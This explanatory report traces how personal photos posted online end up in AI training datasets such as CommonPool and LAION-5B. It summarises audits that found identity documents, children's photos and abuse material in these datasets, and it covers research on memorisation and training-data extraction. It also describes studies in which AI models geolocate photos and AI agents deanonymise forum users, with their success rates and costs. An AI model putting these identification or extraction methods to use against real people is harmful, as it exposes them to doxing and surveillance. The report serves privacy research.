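# Privacy harms from personal photos scraped for AI training and later resold

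## How a posted photo becomes training data

Developers may need millions or billions of photographs to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model that recognises faces, matches pictures to words or makes new pictures. These photographs are the model's training data, the examples that software uses to adjust its internal numbers. Developers have found many of them on the open web, where people had posted them for friends, dates, customers or a small audience. Privacy lawyers call it secondary use when someone uses personal data for a purpose other than the one for which the person shared it.

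The problem affects everyone who appears in a photo, not just the person who posted it, and some of them may never have known it was online. Harm can come years later, after the photo has passed through several hands. In some of the leading cases, a company handed over its own users' photos, or planned to license them, without any scraping (the automated copying of large amounts of material from websites).

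In an invented example, Ana, an adult, comes home from a holiday in 2009 and posts an album on a photo-sharing site. She leaves it public because that is the easiest way to show it to friends who have no account there. The pictures show Ana, her friend Ben, and Ben's five-year-old child. Some of her short captions include first names and the name of the beach. Ben knows vaguely that she posted something, but the child, who is about 22 by the end of 2026, doesn't know about the album.

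### Crawlers and the robots.txt file

Crawlers, or bots, scrape the web by fetching a page and following its links to other pages. Search engines have relied on them since the 1990s. In *The Great Scrape*, the American privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog point out that a crawler can reach any page that opens without a password, while pages behind a login seldom end up in large collections because the crawler would need credentials. Ana's choice of "public" therefore made her beach picture much more likely to be collected. Anyone could have saved it by hand in 2009, but scraping takes so little effort per picture that someone can copy it without ever looking at it.

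A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away from parts of the site by listing them in a text file called robots.txt. The software engineer Martijn Koster devised the scheme in 1994. *RFC 9309*, the formal standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, describes the rules as ones that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they are "not a form of access authorization". If no rule matches a page, the standard treats it as open to crawlers. Many bots comply, according to *The Great Scrape*, though no law or technical barrier forces them to.

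Ana has no control over this, because the file sits at one fixed address for the whole site and only the site's owner can edit it. An owner who wants visitors from search engines has a reason to let crawlers in.

### From web archive to dataset

AI developers do not need to crawl the web themselves. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the organisation as a non-profit that gives researchers, companies and individuals a free copy of the internet, though its crawler usually collects only a random sample of a site's pages. The crawler obeys robots.txt, so a site can block it with two lines of text. Each snapshot records pages that are online when the crawler visits, however old they are, so a 2009 album that was never taken down can appear in a snapshot from 2014 or 2020.

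Dataset makers turn such archives into image-text datasets, which are large tables of image web addresses and captions. Users then download the images from those addresses. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the largest public examples, CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. The team started with Common Crawl's snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and extracted the address of every image that came with alt text, the description that a web page attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it. This produced about 88 billion distinct pairs. The team tried to download roughly 40 billion of the images between December 2022 and March 2023 and got 16.8 billion, with dead links and throttled connections accounting for much of the gap. Filters for sexual, obscene or threatening material removed about 19 per cent. The team then removed near-copies of the pictures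 it planned to use to test models, and drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from the remaining 13.1 billion.

Ana's beach photo enters the dataset if the site turned her caption into alt text, a snapshot included the page, the picture was still online that winter, and random sampling selected it. No one decides whether the picture is suitable, and Gadre and colleagues state that they did not notify individuals. If a friend reposted the photo elsewhere, both copies could be included, because at that stage the team removed duplicates by address and caption without comparing the images.

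The published table contains image addresses, captions and technical measurements, including the position of each face that a detection program found. It doesn't include the images themselves, so everyone who wants the dataset must scrape the web again. An accompanying script downloads the images and blurs the detected faces unless the user turns the blurring off. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the collection, reported 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets from Hugging Face, the company that hosts them.

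When asked about consent, Gadre and colleagues said they respected robots.txt files. Common Crawl did so when it visited, but the audit by Hong and colleagues found that the download script ignores the site-wide file and looks only for a "no robots" tag attached to the individual image. Many site owners tightened their robots.txt files only from 2023 on, once they saw what AI developers were collecting, and by then the addresses were already in the table.

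Deleting a photo at its source only partly works. When Hong and colleagues ran the script on a random thousandth of the collection in April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links failed, though all had worked two years earlier. About a third of the failures were dead links, and in nearly a fifth the server refused permission. If Ana had deleted her album in 2024, anyone downloading the collection in 2025 would not have received her pictures, but earlier downloaders would still have their copies. The table would also still list her caption, which includes Ben's name.

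### Training and release

Next, a model developer downloads the images and trains a model on them. CommonPool's makers trained models that score how well a picture fits a piece of text. They meant the collection for research, but their licence for the table does not forbid commercial use. Developers often keep their training data secret, so it is unclear whether any commercial product uses CommonPool. There is firmer evidence of commercial use for LAION-5B, an older table of some five billion pairs from the same archive that overlaps substantially with CommonPool. According to Hong and colleagues, the makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. All three are AI models that generate new pictures from a text request or a reference photo. The developer then sells access to the model or publishes it for download, and the photo contributes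 indirectly to whatever users make with it.

What that part amounts to depends on what training does. A model consists largely of adjustable numbers, its weights. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, set out the procedure for the kind of image generator that Stable Diffusion is. The software takes Ana's photo, x, and mixes in random noise, ε, to get a spoiled version:

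x′ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ runs from 1, which leaves the photo clean, down to 0, which leaves pure noise. The model, f, receives the noisy picture x′ and the caption and estimates the noise ε. The software measures the error, ‖ε − f(x′, t)‖², adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with another picture. After enough rounds, the model can start from pure noise and remove it in stages to produce a new picture that fits the user's request.

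The finished model does not have room for the photos themselves. The version of Stable Diffusion that Nasr and colleagues examined had 890 million weights and had gone through training on 160 million images, which comes to five or six weights per image. A single colour picture at the size the model works with, 512 by 512 pixels, takes about 786,000 numbers. Ana's photo has shifted many weights by tiny amounts, and so has everyone else's. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, who write mainly about text, stress that a model is not a database with an entry for each example, and that even its builders usually cannot say where in the weights a given piece of information lies. (Lemley, a law professor, has in the past represented AI companies in copyright suits, but the technical point is common ground among researchers.)

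An exception is memorisation, in which a model stores a training example closely enough to reproduce it. Nasr and colleagues looked for it where they thought it most likely, among the 350,000 most-repeated images in Stable Diffusion's training data. They generated 500 pictures from each image's caption and searched for captions that kept producing nearly the same result. Among the 175 million generated pictures, they identified 109 near-copies of training images. Most of the originals had appeared in the training data at least a hundred times, and 58 per cent of the extracted images showed a recognisable person as the main subject. The team recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual images from Stable Diffusion. Imagen, a larger model with a smaller training set, reproduced three out of 500 such images, each of which had occurred only once in its training data.

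Later research qualifies this picture. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises findings that captions matter about as much as repetition in memorisation, and notes that established extraction methods rely on help such as knowing the captions or the training set beforehand. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced one known image layout in full, but still produced a person in the same distinctive pose. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) observes that a model that had memorised everything could only make copies. Researchers have not reconciled the competing explanations for why working models mostly produce new pictures instead.

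A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce in full a holiday photo that appeared on one web page, though this cannot be ruled out. Courts have so far considered the question under copyright law, and they have disagreed. Lemley and Cooper contrast a 2025 Munich ruling that ChatGPT incorporated copyrighted song lyrics with an English ruling the same year that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of photos belonging to the picture agency Getty Images.

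### Training compared with a searchable index

A face search service takes a photo of a face and returns other photos of the same person. It depends on information about individual photos that an image generator mostly loses. For each face in each scraped photo, the operator computes a faceprint, which is a list of numbers that lets software match two photos of one person. The operator stores the faceprint with a link to the picture or a copy of it. When a customer uploads a photo, the software computes its faceprint and returns the entries with the closest faceprints. Clearview AI, whose customers are largely police forces, and PimEyes both scraped billions of photos for such tools, according to *The Great Scrape*.

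A single copy of Ana's beach photo would be enough to produce three entries in an index of this kind, one for each face. An image generator usually memorises a photo only after training on many copies of it, and even then chance plays a large part. An operator can also find and delete an index entry, but nobody knows how to find and remove one photo's effect on a model's weights.

The two uses can overlap because the software that computes faceprints is itself a trained model. A photo may therefore help train a face recognition system without being added to its index. A developer may keep the downloaded image files long after training ends, and deleting them does not change the model.

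### The parties

By this point the photo has passed through the hands of people Ana has never dealt with. In principle the list runs as follows.

| Party | What they do | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Depicted person | Appears in the photo | Ana, Ben, Ben's child |
| Poster | Puts the photo online | Ana |
| Website | Hosts the photo, sets the terms and the robots.txt file | The photo-sharing site |
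| Archiver | Copies web pages in bulk and keeps them | A non-profit web archive |
| Dataset maker | Selects addresses and captions and publishes the table | A university team |
| Model developer | Downloads the images and trains a model | A company Ana has not heard of |
| Model user | Makes pictures or runs searches with the product | Anyone with an account |
| Buyer | Pays for the images, or for access to them | A later owner or customer of the site |

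One organisation can fill several rows, as Clearview AI did when it scraped the photos, built the index and sold the searches. Ana has an agreement only with the website, while Ben has none and his child had no say. A buyer can enter at almost any stage, since a website can sell its archive as easily as a developer can sell access to a model.

### Platforms and private hand-overs

Photos can also become training data without an outsider scraping them, when a platform trains its own models on users' uploads or licenses them to another developer. Fortune reported in *Meta is once again playing with fire in Europe* (2025) that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in April 2025 that it would train on the public posts and comments of adult users in Europe, a plan it had paused in 2024 after privacy complaints. The Hamburg data protection authority explained in *Meta starts AI training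 with personal data* (2025) that the plan covered photos, videos and captions, including all public content from earlier years.

If Ana had used Facebook, her 2009 album would have qualified as training data. She could have objected, but an objection covers only future training. Ben could also have objected, but with less effect, because according to the Hamburg data protection authority, an objection does not cover photos of a person on other people's accounts. The limit to adults would not protect the child either, because it depends only on who posted the picture.

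In a private hand-over, one company gives its users' photos to another. The leading example is the dating site OkCupid, one of whose founders was contacted by the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014, according to PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that OkCupid then gave the recipient access to nearly three million user photos, along with location and other information, and set no contractual limits on their use. The two firms had no business relationship, but OkCupid's founders had invested in the recipient. The FTC also alleges that OkCupid and its parent company, Match, concealed the transfer for years. Both settled without admitting wrongdoing. A robots.txt file or a login can't stop such a transfer, because the company that holds the photos makes it.

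## What audits have found in scraped image collections

Researchers can audit the image-text datasets that universities and non-profits publish, because anyone can download and examine them. Outsiders cannot inspect private transfers like OkCupid's or the training data that AI developers keep secret. The published collections are too large to audit completely. Viewing every picture in CommonPool at one per second would take about 400 years without a break. Some auditors check a random sample to estimate what the whole collection contains. Others search for one kind of picture, which can establish that it is there but not how common it is.

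### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues audited the small version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million image-caption pairs drawn at random, or 0.1 per cent of the whole. In April 2025 they ran the standard download script with its default settings, as an ordinary user would. Text-recognition software read any writing visible in the pictures, and a Microsoft program called Presidio flagged likely names, addresses and account numbers in that writing and in the captions. Presidio raised many false alarms, sometimes mistaking random digits for identity numbers, so the team used it only to pick candidates. They counted images of documents such as passports and résumés only after a person had looked at them.

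An audit of the CommonPool dataset found credit cards with the holder's full name and security code, US driving licences and social security numbers, passports from several countries, and birth certificates, mostly of celebrities. The researchers did not estimate how many such documents the full collection holds. Many were on general image-hosting sites, where it is hard to tell whether the owner uploaded the picture or someone else posted it after a data breach. In one case the researchers traced a military document showing a social security number to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool's link pointed to a copy on a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

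For résumés, the team could estimate a total for the whole collection. They searched a sample of one thousandth of it by keyword and found 3,634 images that still downloaded. Annotators removed illegible pages, unrelated pictures and obvious fakes, which left 805. They then looked each person up online and kept the 168 résumés that matched a LinkedIn profile or press coverage on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. Scaled up, this gives about 168,000 résumés, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The team's headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range, and it leaves out anyone without a profile they could find.

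Most of the 168 résumés gave contact details such as a phone number or address. Some mentioned religion, disability, marital status or a criminal record, and some gave facts about other people, such as children's dates of birth. Job seekers may well want strangers to read their résumés, but 107 of the 168 came from image servers belonging to Bing and Pinterest, which suggests that many had been copied from the sites where applicants first posted them. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had records for only 70 of the web addresses, mostly from before 2022, when few people had heard of generative AI.

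The team also searched for full names next to words for religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. This produced 142 pairs, of which 139 showed a face. Many concerned celebrities whose background is common knowledge. One showed a couple, with a caption naming a high-school student at a queer event. The student had submitted the photo for a news article. (Hong and colleagues altered details in their published examples so that readers could not find the people.)

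Cameras and phones write invisible Exif tags into image files, which can include the time, the place and the name of the camera's owner. CommonPool's download script extracts and stores these tags. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. The team re-read 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6 per cent. That implies about 29,000 such images in the sample and, if the sample is typical, some 29 million in the collection. About 6 per cent of the images with exact coordinates also had a full name in another tag. Ana's file could therefore contain the beach's location even if her caption left it out.

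The evidence about children is thinner. Keyword searches found children's passports and birth certificates, and a photo of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. These often came from news articles and blogs, where the parents may have agreed to publication. Websites that belong to certification schemes under the US children's privacy law supplied 315 pairs, only 14 of which showed a child's face. About 13,000 more came from sites that the internet company Cloudflare rates as safe for children, and these mainly showed toys and cartoons.

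### Faces that the blurring missed

CommonPool's makers relied on automatic blurring to protect the people in the pictures. In their own tests, SCRFD, the free face detector they chose, found 90.5 per cent of faces, while Amazon's commercial Rekognition found 93.8 per cent. Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random image-text pairs and checked by hand the 1,445 images in which it detected a face and SCRFD detected none. Real people appeared in 854 of them, and the rest were drawings or false alarms. At that rate, CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs would include about 109 million images of real people whose faces SCRFD missed, with a confidence interval from 100 to 119 million. This is a minimum, since Rekognition misses faces too.

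Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20), which would make them hard for a stranger to recognise, but the team also found many sharp portraits. Of the 854 images, 155 came with a location, 52 came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about six million unblurred pictures of young children. SCRFD also missed more faces in dark images and more young faces, though the ages are unreliable estimates from Rekognition.

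Blurring faces does not remove names from captions, and some newer collections do not blur faces at all. *MONET* (2026), a large set of web and synthetic images for training image generators, may include identifiable people, according to its documentation, which adds, "We do not perform face blurring." Its makers also used a model to label the apparent age, gender and skin tone of the people in each image. They intend the labels for statistics about the collection as a whole.

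Hong and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds. They analysed text mainly in English, and their software overlooks personal information that does not follow a standard pattern. Checking by hand limited them to a sample, and a sample of one in a thousand will probably contain no example of something that occurs only a few hundred times in the collection. About a fifth of the images had become unavailable by April 2025, so the team examined a somewhat different set from the one developers downloaded in 2023. The paper also argues for stricter privacy law, but its counts do not depend on that argument.

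### Medical photos and children's photos in LAION-5B

CommonPool was intended as a successor to LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. Within months, outsiders began finding private pictures in LAION-5B. A Californian artist known as Lapine searched it using Have I Been Trained, a tool that a group of artists had built for checking such datasets. She found two photos that her surgeon had taken almost a decade earlier after procedures for a genetic disorder, according to Biometric Update's *Private medical record photos spotted in biometrics training dataset*. She had signed a form that limited their use to her medical record.

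Nobody knows how the photos reached the web. The surgeon had died in 2018, and Lapine believes someone stole them from the surgeon's files. She had not posted them, so the usual argument that people choose what to put online does not apply to her. Reporters from the technology site Ars Technica confirmed the find and saw thousands of similar patient photos in the collection, though they could not determine the legal status of each. When Lapine asked LAION for help, an engineer suggested having the photos removed at their source, because LAION distributes only links. The dataset does not include her name with the photos, according to PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022).

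Medical pictures often have identifying text printed on the image itself, where a search of captions would miss it. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) describes an audit that looked for such text on pregnancy ultrasound scans in the LAION-400M image collection. The auditors enlarged and rotated the scans until software could read the lettering, then searched the text for names, places, dates and phone numbers.

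In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Without viewing the material, the researchers compared the images' digital fingerprints with those kept by child-protection organisations, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. In response, LAION (2023) took its datasets, including LAION-5B, offline on 19 December.

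In 2024, while LAION was working on a cleaned version of its dataset, Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, reported finding 170 identifiable photos of Brazilian children from at least ten states in the original. Its *Australia*, published the same year, added 190 photos, covering every Australian state and territory. Some captions or web addresses contained the child's name, and many pictures could be traced to a time and place. One shows two boys aged three and four in front of a mural, with a caption giving their full names, ages and preschool in Perth.

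Human Rights Watch says it reviewed less than 0.0001 per cent of the 5.85 billion pairs, or fewer than 5,850. It calls its counts a likely undercount, which is surely right, but nobody can scale them up as Hong and colleagues scaled theirs. If the reviewed pairs had been a random sample, 170 finds would imply at least 170 million identifiable photos of Brazilian children, in a country of little more than 200 million people. The reviewers presumably searched for such photos.

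Many of the photos that Human Rights Watch found in LAION-5B came from personal blogs or photo-sharing sites, where families had posted them for a few people to see, in some cases a decade before the dataset existed. Human Rights Watch could not find these photos through an ordinary online search. Schools and hired photographers had uploaded others. One picture was a still from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The video's creator had set it to "unlisted", which keeps it out of YouTube's search results.

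LAION confirmed that the photos were in the collection and promised to remove them. It also argued that the best protection was for children and their guardians to take the pictures off the public web. It denied that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim, but that denial goes too far, since Carlini, Hayes and colleagues extracted near-copies of photos of people from Stable Diffusion in their 2023 paper *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. Human Rights Watch, however, overstates the risk when it calls such models notorious for leaking private information, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a picture that appeared only on one family blog.

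The two organisations also disagree about the photos. According to LAION (2024), Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links, and an inspection confirmed private information about children in only some of them. LAION removed every match anyway, but it does not say how many links were confirmed or what it counted as private.

LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs. It had compared its records with some 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links to suspected abuse material, including the 1,008 identified in the Stanford report. It regards 2,236 as an upper limit, because many of the links were probably dead. LAION had filtered the original collection for such material before release and now concedes that automatic filters alone are not reliable enough.

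LAION urged everyone who held the old version to switch to the reissued one, but it could not recall copies or the models that developers had already trained on them. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, calling for "tainted models" to be withdrawn. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for making explicit pictures, remained easy to obtain until the company Runway ML removed it around the time of the reissue.

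### The afterlife of early face datasets

Until the mid-2000s, face recognition researchers worked mostly with photographs taken in laboratories. Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, contained 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, scraped from Yahoo News articles. *About Face* (2021), a survey of face datasets, describes it as the first benchmark, or standard test, to use images from the web.

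Later collections included more of people's private lives. University of Washington researchers built MegaFace from photos on the sharing site Flickr. In 2019 IBM took about a million Flickr photos for Diversity in Faces and added measurements of each face. IBM said it wanted to make recognition software fairer across different groups of people. The photographers had published the pictures under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. Those licences deal with the photographer's copyright, and the people in the pictures usually had no say in them.

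In 2016 Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M, with about 10 million images of some 100,000 people. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that, despite its name, the collection also included people who have to maintain an online presence for their work. Journalists and researchers pointed this out in 2019 and found that companies tied to mass surveillance were using the dataset. Microsoft took it down that year, saying "the research challenge is over".

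In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan traced how other researchers had used Labeled Faces in the Wild, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, a withdrawn dataset that was filmed by cameras on the Duke University campus, not scraped. They listed datasets and models derived from these three, collected the papers that cited any of them, and read a sample of 946 papers to see which data each had used.

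In a sample covering a fifth of the relevant papers, those published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times, a year after Microsoft had withdrawn it. The full number was probably around 270. The original files were still available on two file-sharing and archive sites, and five derived datasets still included images from it. Microsoft had not clearly told researchers to stop using the data. The licence, which forbade redistribution, disappeared when the dataset's website was taken down.

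Peng and colleagues also found that 21 of the 41 derivatives they identified made new uses of the pictures possible. One added masks to the faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild so that software could learn to recognise people who cover their faces. Seven derivatives added labels such as gender, race or "attractiveness". MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but just three of the 21 online repositories with models trained on it passed that restriction on. Peng and colleagues caution that their evidence of commercial use is anecdotal, and that they had no systematic way to find every derivative.

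Many of those who reused the data had respectable reasons. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists collections that draw on MS-Celeb-1M to test whether face recognition works equally well across ethnic groups. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), a study of what such collection means for the people pictured, used a cleaned copy that a group at Imperial College London had offered for a competition.

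Researchers were still reusing scraped face collections in 2026. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) wanted to test methods that disguise a face while keeping features such as expression and age. To get enough faces, they merged four existing datasets, including MegaFace and a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M, into a pool of about 70 million images. They kept 99,928 images of 2,069 people, sharpened many of the blurry ones with restoration software and released the result as a new benchmark for privacy research. The benchmark may include sharpened portraits of people whose photos Microsoft collected in 2016.

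### From presence in a dataset to harm

Auditors who find a photo in a collection may not be able to tell where it came from. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) explains that dataset makers record the address of the image file but not that of the page it appeared on. An auditor therefore sees a face and a caption without the album or news story around them. The site owner may also have since put a different picture at the same address. Hong and colleagues found that one website, the source of an estimated 50 million image-text pairs in CommonPool, now shows a login screen. They could not determine whether the login was already there when the crawler visited, and so whether those pictures had ever been public.

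Tracing a photo after it enters a dataset is harder still, because dataset makers can count downloads but seldom know which models developers trained on the data. Even a photo that was used in training may never affect the person in it. Human Rights Watch cites at least 85 girls in Brazil and about 50 in Melbourne who reported that people had used AI to make sexual images of them. The images were made from photos on the girls' social media accounts, and Human Rights Watch does not claim that any of those photos was in LAION-5B. It argues that training on photos of real children helps image generators produce convincing pictures of children. That is plausible for the collection as a whole, but any single photo contributes very little, and a classmate can make a fake of a girl whose photos were never in a dataset.

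Lapine still felt wronged that the pictures were included, even before anyone had misused them. A leak was bad enough, she said, but "now it's part of a product". An audit can show that a photo is in a dataset, but not whether its inclusion amounts to harm. If auditors found Ana's beach photo in CommonPool, Ben would learn that strangers could obtain a picture of his child together with his own name, but not whether any of them had done anything with it.

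## How old photos come to harm people

Whether a photo's presence in a dataset wrongs the person in it is a question for law and ethics. More tangible harm occurs when someone takes a further step, such as matching the face to a name, inferring something the poster never disclosed, getting an image generator to reproduce the picture, or using the picture to make a fake. A generator can reproduce a photo only if the photo was in its training data. The other harms require only that someone has a copy today, whether from a dataset, an old backup or the page where it was first posted.

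### Matching a face to a name

Anyone who has a photo with a name attached can use it to identify the same face in unnamed photos. An old profile picture or a captioned holiday album can therefore reveal the identity of someone who appears under a pseudonym elsewhere.

Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman (2014), in *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality*, measured how well face recognition software on sale around 2011 could link pseudonymous dating profiles to named Facebook profiles. Using only what a search engine showed to anyone, they collected names and main photos from Facebook profiles that seemed to belong to people in one North American city, which gave them 110,984 faces. They then ran the software on every possible pairing of these faces with 5,818 profiles from the same city on a popular dating site. The 500 million comparisons took about 15 hours.

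The team did not know who the daters were, so they recruited people to judge the software's best match for each dating profile. At least two-thirds of the judges saw a likely or definite match for 369 profiles (6.3 per cent), and a simple majority did for 610 (10.5 per cent). The team's headline figure of one in ten uses the simple majority, and some of those matches may be lookalikes. But the test also lowered the figure by using only one named photo per person, counting only the software's top choice, and missing daters who had no Facebook account.

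In another experiment, 93 passers-by on a college campus sat for three webcam pictures. While they filled in a survey, the software compared their faces with 353,234 faces from the Facebook pages of the college's members. For 31 per cent of the volunteers, three judges agreed that the ten best results included the right person. The search took about three seconds per volunteer. One volunteer had predicted that the software would fail because of his privacy settings, but it found him in a photo that a friend had uploaded. Ben is in a similar position. He never posted the beach picture, but Ana's caption includes his name.

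A name can lead to other personal information. Eighteen of the volunteers whom the software had identified later checked the team's inferences about them. The team had listed five interests for each person from their Facebook profiles, and about three-quarters were right. The team also predicted the first five digits of each person's US social security number from their date and place of birth, getting them right within four attempts for five of the 18. The group is tiny, but blind guesses would almost never succeed.

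Searching one city or one college made the task easier because smaller searches return fewer false matches. If software wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in a thousand, a search through 110,984 faces will return about 110 lookalikes, and a search through a billion will return a million. Software had to become far more accurate before large searches were useful, and it did. Acquisti and colleagues cite US government tests in which the best program, at that rate of false matches, missed 54 per cent of true matches in 1997 and 0.3 per cent in 2010. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the best programs failed in only about 0.2 per cent of searches through some 26 million portraits.

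Those portraits were mostly of good quality. Small, dark or side-on faces are harder to match, and so is a young child's face when the only other pictures show an adult. Ben's child, whom Ana photographed at five, so has some protection that Ana and Ben lack. Better software also works on old pictures of adults, so a dating photo that did not lead to a name in 2011 may do so now if someone kept a copy. Companies that sell face search have already collected photos. Wrong matches can also cause harm, because the person searching may act against the wrong person.

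### Inferring traits, places and identities

Software can also guess at traits that neither the picture nor its caption states. In 2018 the Stanford researchers Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a study that used software to predict sexual orientation from photos on a US dating site, where members had stated which sex they were looking for. Given one photo each of a gay man and a straight man, the software picked out the gay man 81 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for human judges. With five photos of each man, the software was right 91 per cent of the time. Accuracy was lower for women. Wang and Kosinski presented the work as a warning about privacy.

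They also suggested that hormones before birth might influence both faces and sexual orientation, which drew strong criticism. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell argued that the software could have relied on glasses, make-up, beards and the angle at which people hold the camera. In their survey, gay and straight people differed on such points. The original study also covered only white users of a dating site, where people choose photos to attract a particular audience.

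If the critics are right, the software would probably do worse on ordinary photos, but the dating photos would still reveal something their owners had not meant to share widely. Either way, the software would often be wrong. Suppose a program were right 80% of the time for both gay and straight men. Among 1,000 men of whom 50 are gay, it would flag 40 of the 50 as gay, and 190 of the other 950. A hostile employer or police force could persecute anyone flagged, correctly or not.

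The evidence on location is firmer, because researchers can check a guess against a photo's true coordinates. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photos in California, including more than 100 selfies and other scenes staged to resemble social media posts, and asked AI models where each was taken. With three guesses, OpenAI's GPT-5 came within 564 metres for 22 per cent of the photos, close enough that California's privacy law treats the location as sensitive personal information. Apart from Anthropic's Claude models, which seldom gave a usable address, the reasoning models were on average about twice as accurate as 268 people without special training. The team had deliberately included clues such as house numbers and number plates, and accuracy was lower for photos taken at or near a home.

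Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, tested how well AI models could locate 525 outdoor photos from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7 per cent of them within one kilometre and 58.5 per cent within 25 kilometres, for about 17 US cents per photo. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 17 per cent within one kilometre. Broad features of a scene mainly helped the models find the right region, while small local details helped them find the exact spot. All but 46 of the photos came from existing public collections, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would inflate the results. But these are small, cheap models, and stronger ones may do better.

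Shi and colleagues also built a tool that edits a photo's most revealing details before a person posts it. It cut Gemini's success rate at locating photos to within one kilometre to 3.8 per cent. It can't help Ana, though, because she can't edit the copies of her album that other people already hold. Removing the location tag from those copies would not fully protect her either, since a model may recognise the place from what is visible.

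The text in a profile can also identify people, even without a photo. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could name the people behind online accounts from their posts. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave the agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. It correctly named 226 users (67 per cent), named 25 wrongly and mostly declined to guess about the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

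Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish a link to their LinkedIn profile are probably easier to identify than most, because they are not hiding. In a more realistic test, the agent used partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists, published by Anthropic, and tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research. The team judged that the agent named nine correctly and two wrongly, but could not fully verify this. The team also used another method to link accounts belonging to the same person across film forums on Reddit. At 99 per cent precision, it found only 2.8 per cent of the links.

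Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonymous users can no longer rely on practical obscurity, the protection people have when information is accessible but scattered and hard to find. Their results don't support so broad a conclusion, since most of the scientists and nearly all of the film fans remained unidentified. They do show that a search that might take an investigator hours can now cost a few dollars. This is bad for people with old accounts, who may have revealed a little about themselves in each of hundreds of posts. The experiments did not use photos, so they don't measure how much a face match would add.

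### Reproducing a training photo

If an image generator has memorised a photo, someone with the right prompt can make it reproduce the photo even after the poster has deleted the original. The harm could therefore come years after the photo disappeared from the web.

Nasr and colleagues extracted near-copies of about one in every 3,200 of the much-repeated images they tried from Stable Diffusion. From Imagen they recovered 23 of the 1,000 most-repeated images. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the Imagen test covered only the most-repeated images. The team did not count a new, recognisable picture of Barack Obama as a near-copy, although they note that such pictures could also harm someone's privacy. A model may therefore have learned a famous person's face from many photos without memorising any one of them.

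To find out what drives memorisation, the team also trained small models on a standard set of tiny pictures. From about a million generated images, they recovered 1,280 training pictures, or 2.5 per cent of the set. They also tried to tell whether a given picture had been in the training data without making the model reproduce it. When they allowed one false alarm in a hundred, they detected 7 per cent of the training pictures in the crudest models and nearly all in the best models. Anyone who wanted to check Ana's beach photo this way would need to have a copy of it already.

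Models trained on small, specialised collections can memorise far more of their training images. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites a study of medical images in which a model leaked 59 per cent of a small set of blood vessel scans. Another model leaked 33 per cent of a larger set of knee scans. If a small model were trained only on photos from a hospital or dating site, the people in them would face a much higher risk than people whose photos are among billions in a training set.

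Later work suggests that near-exact copying by Stable Diffusion is uncommon, even among images that researchers regard as memorised. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) examined 61 such images and found that the model closely reproduced only five. A looser comparison, which mostly captures a picture's layout, matched 31 of the 61, but it also matched 11 images in a comparison group that the team did not regard as memorised. A layout without the original face or background usually reveals little about anyone.

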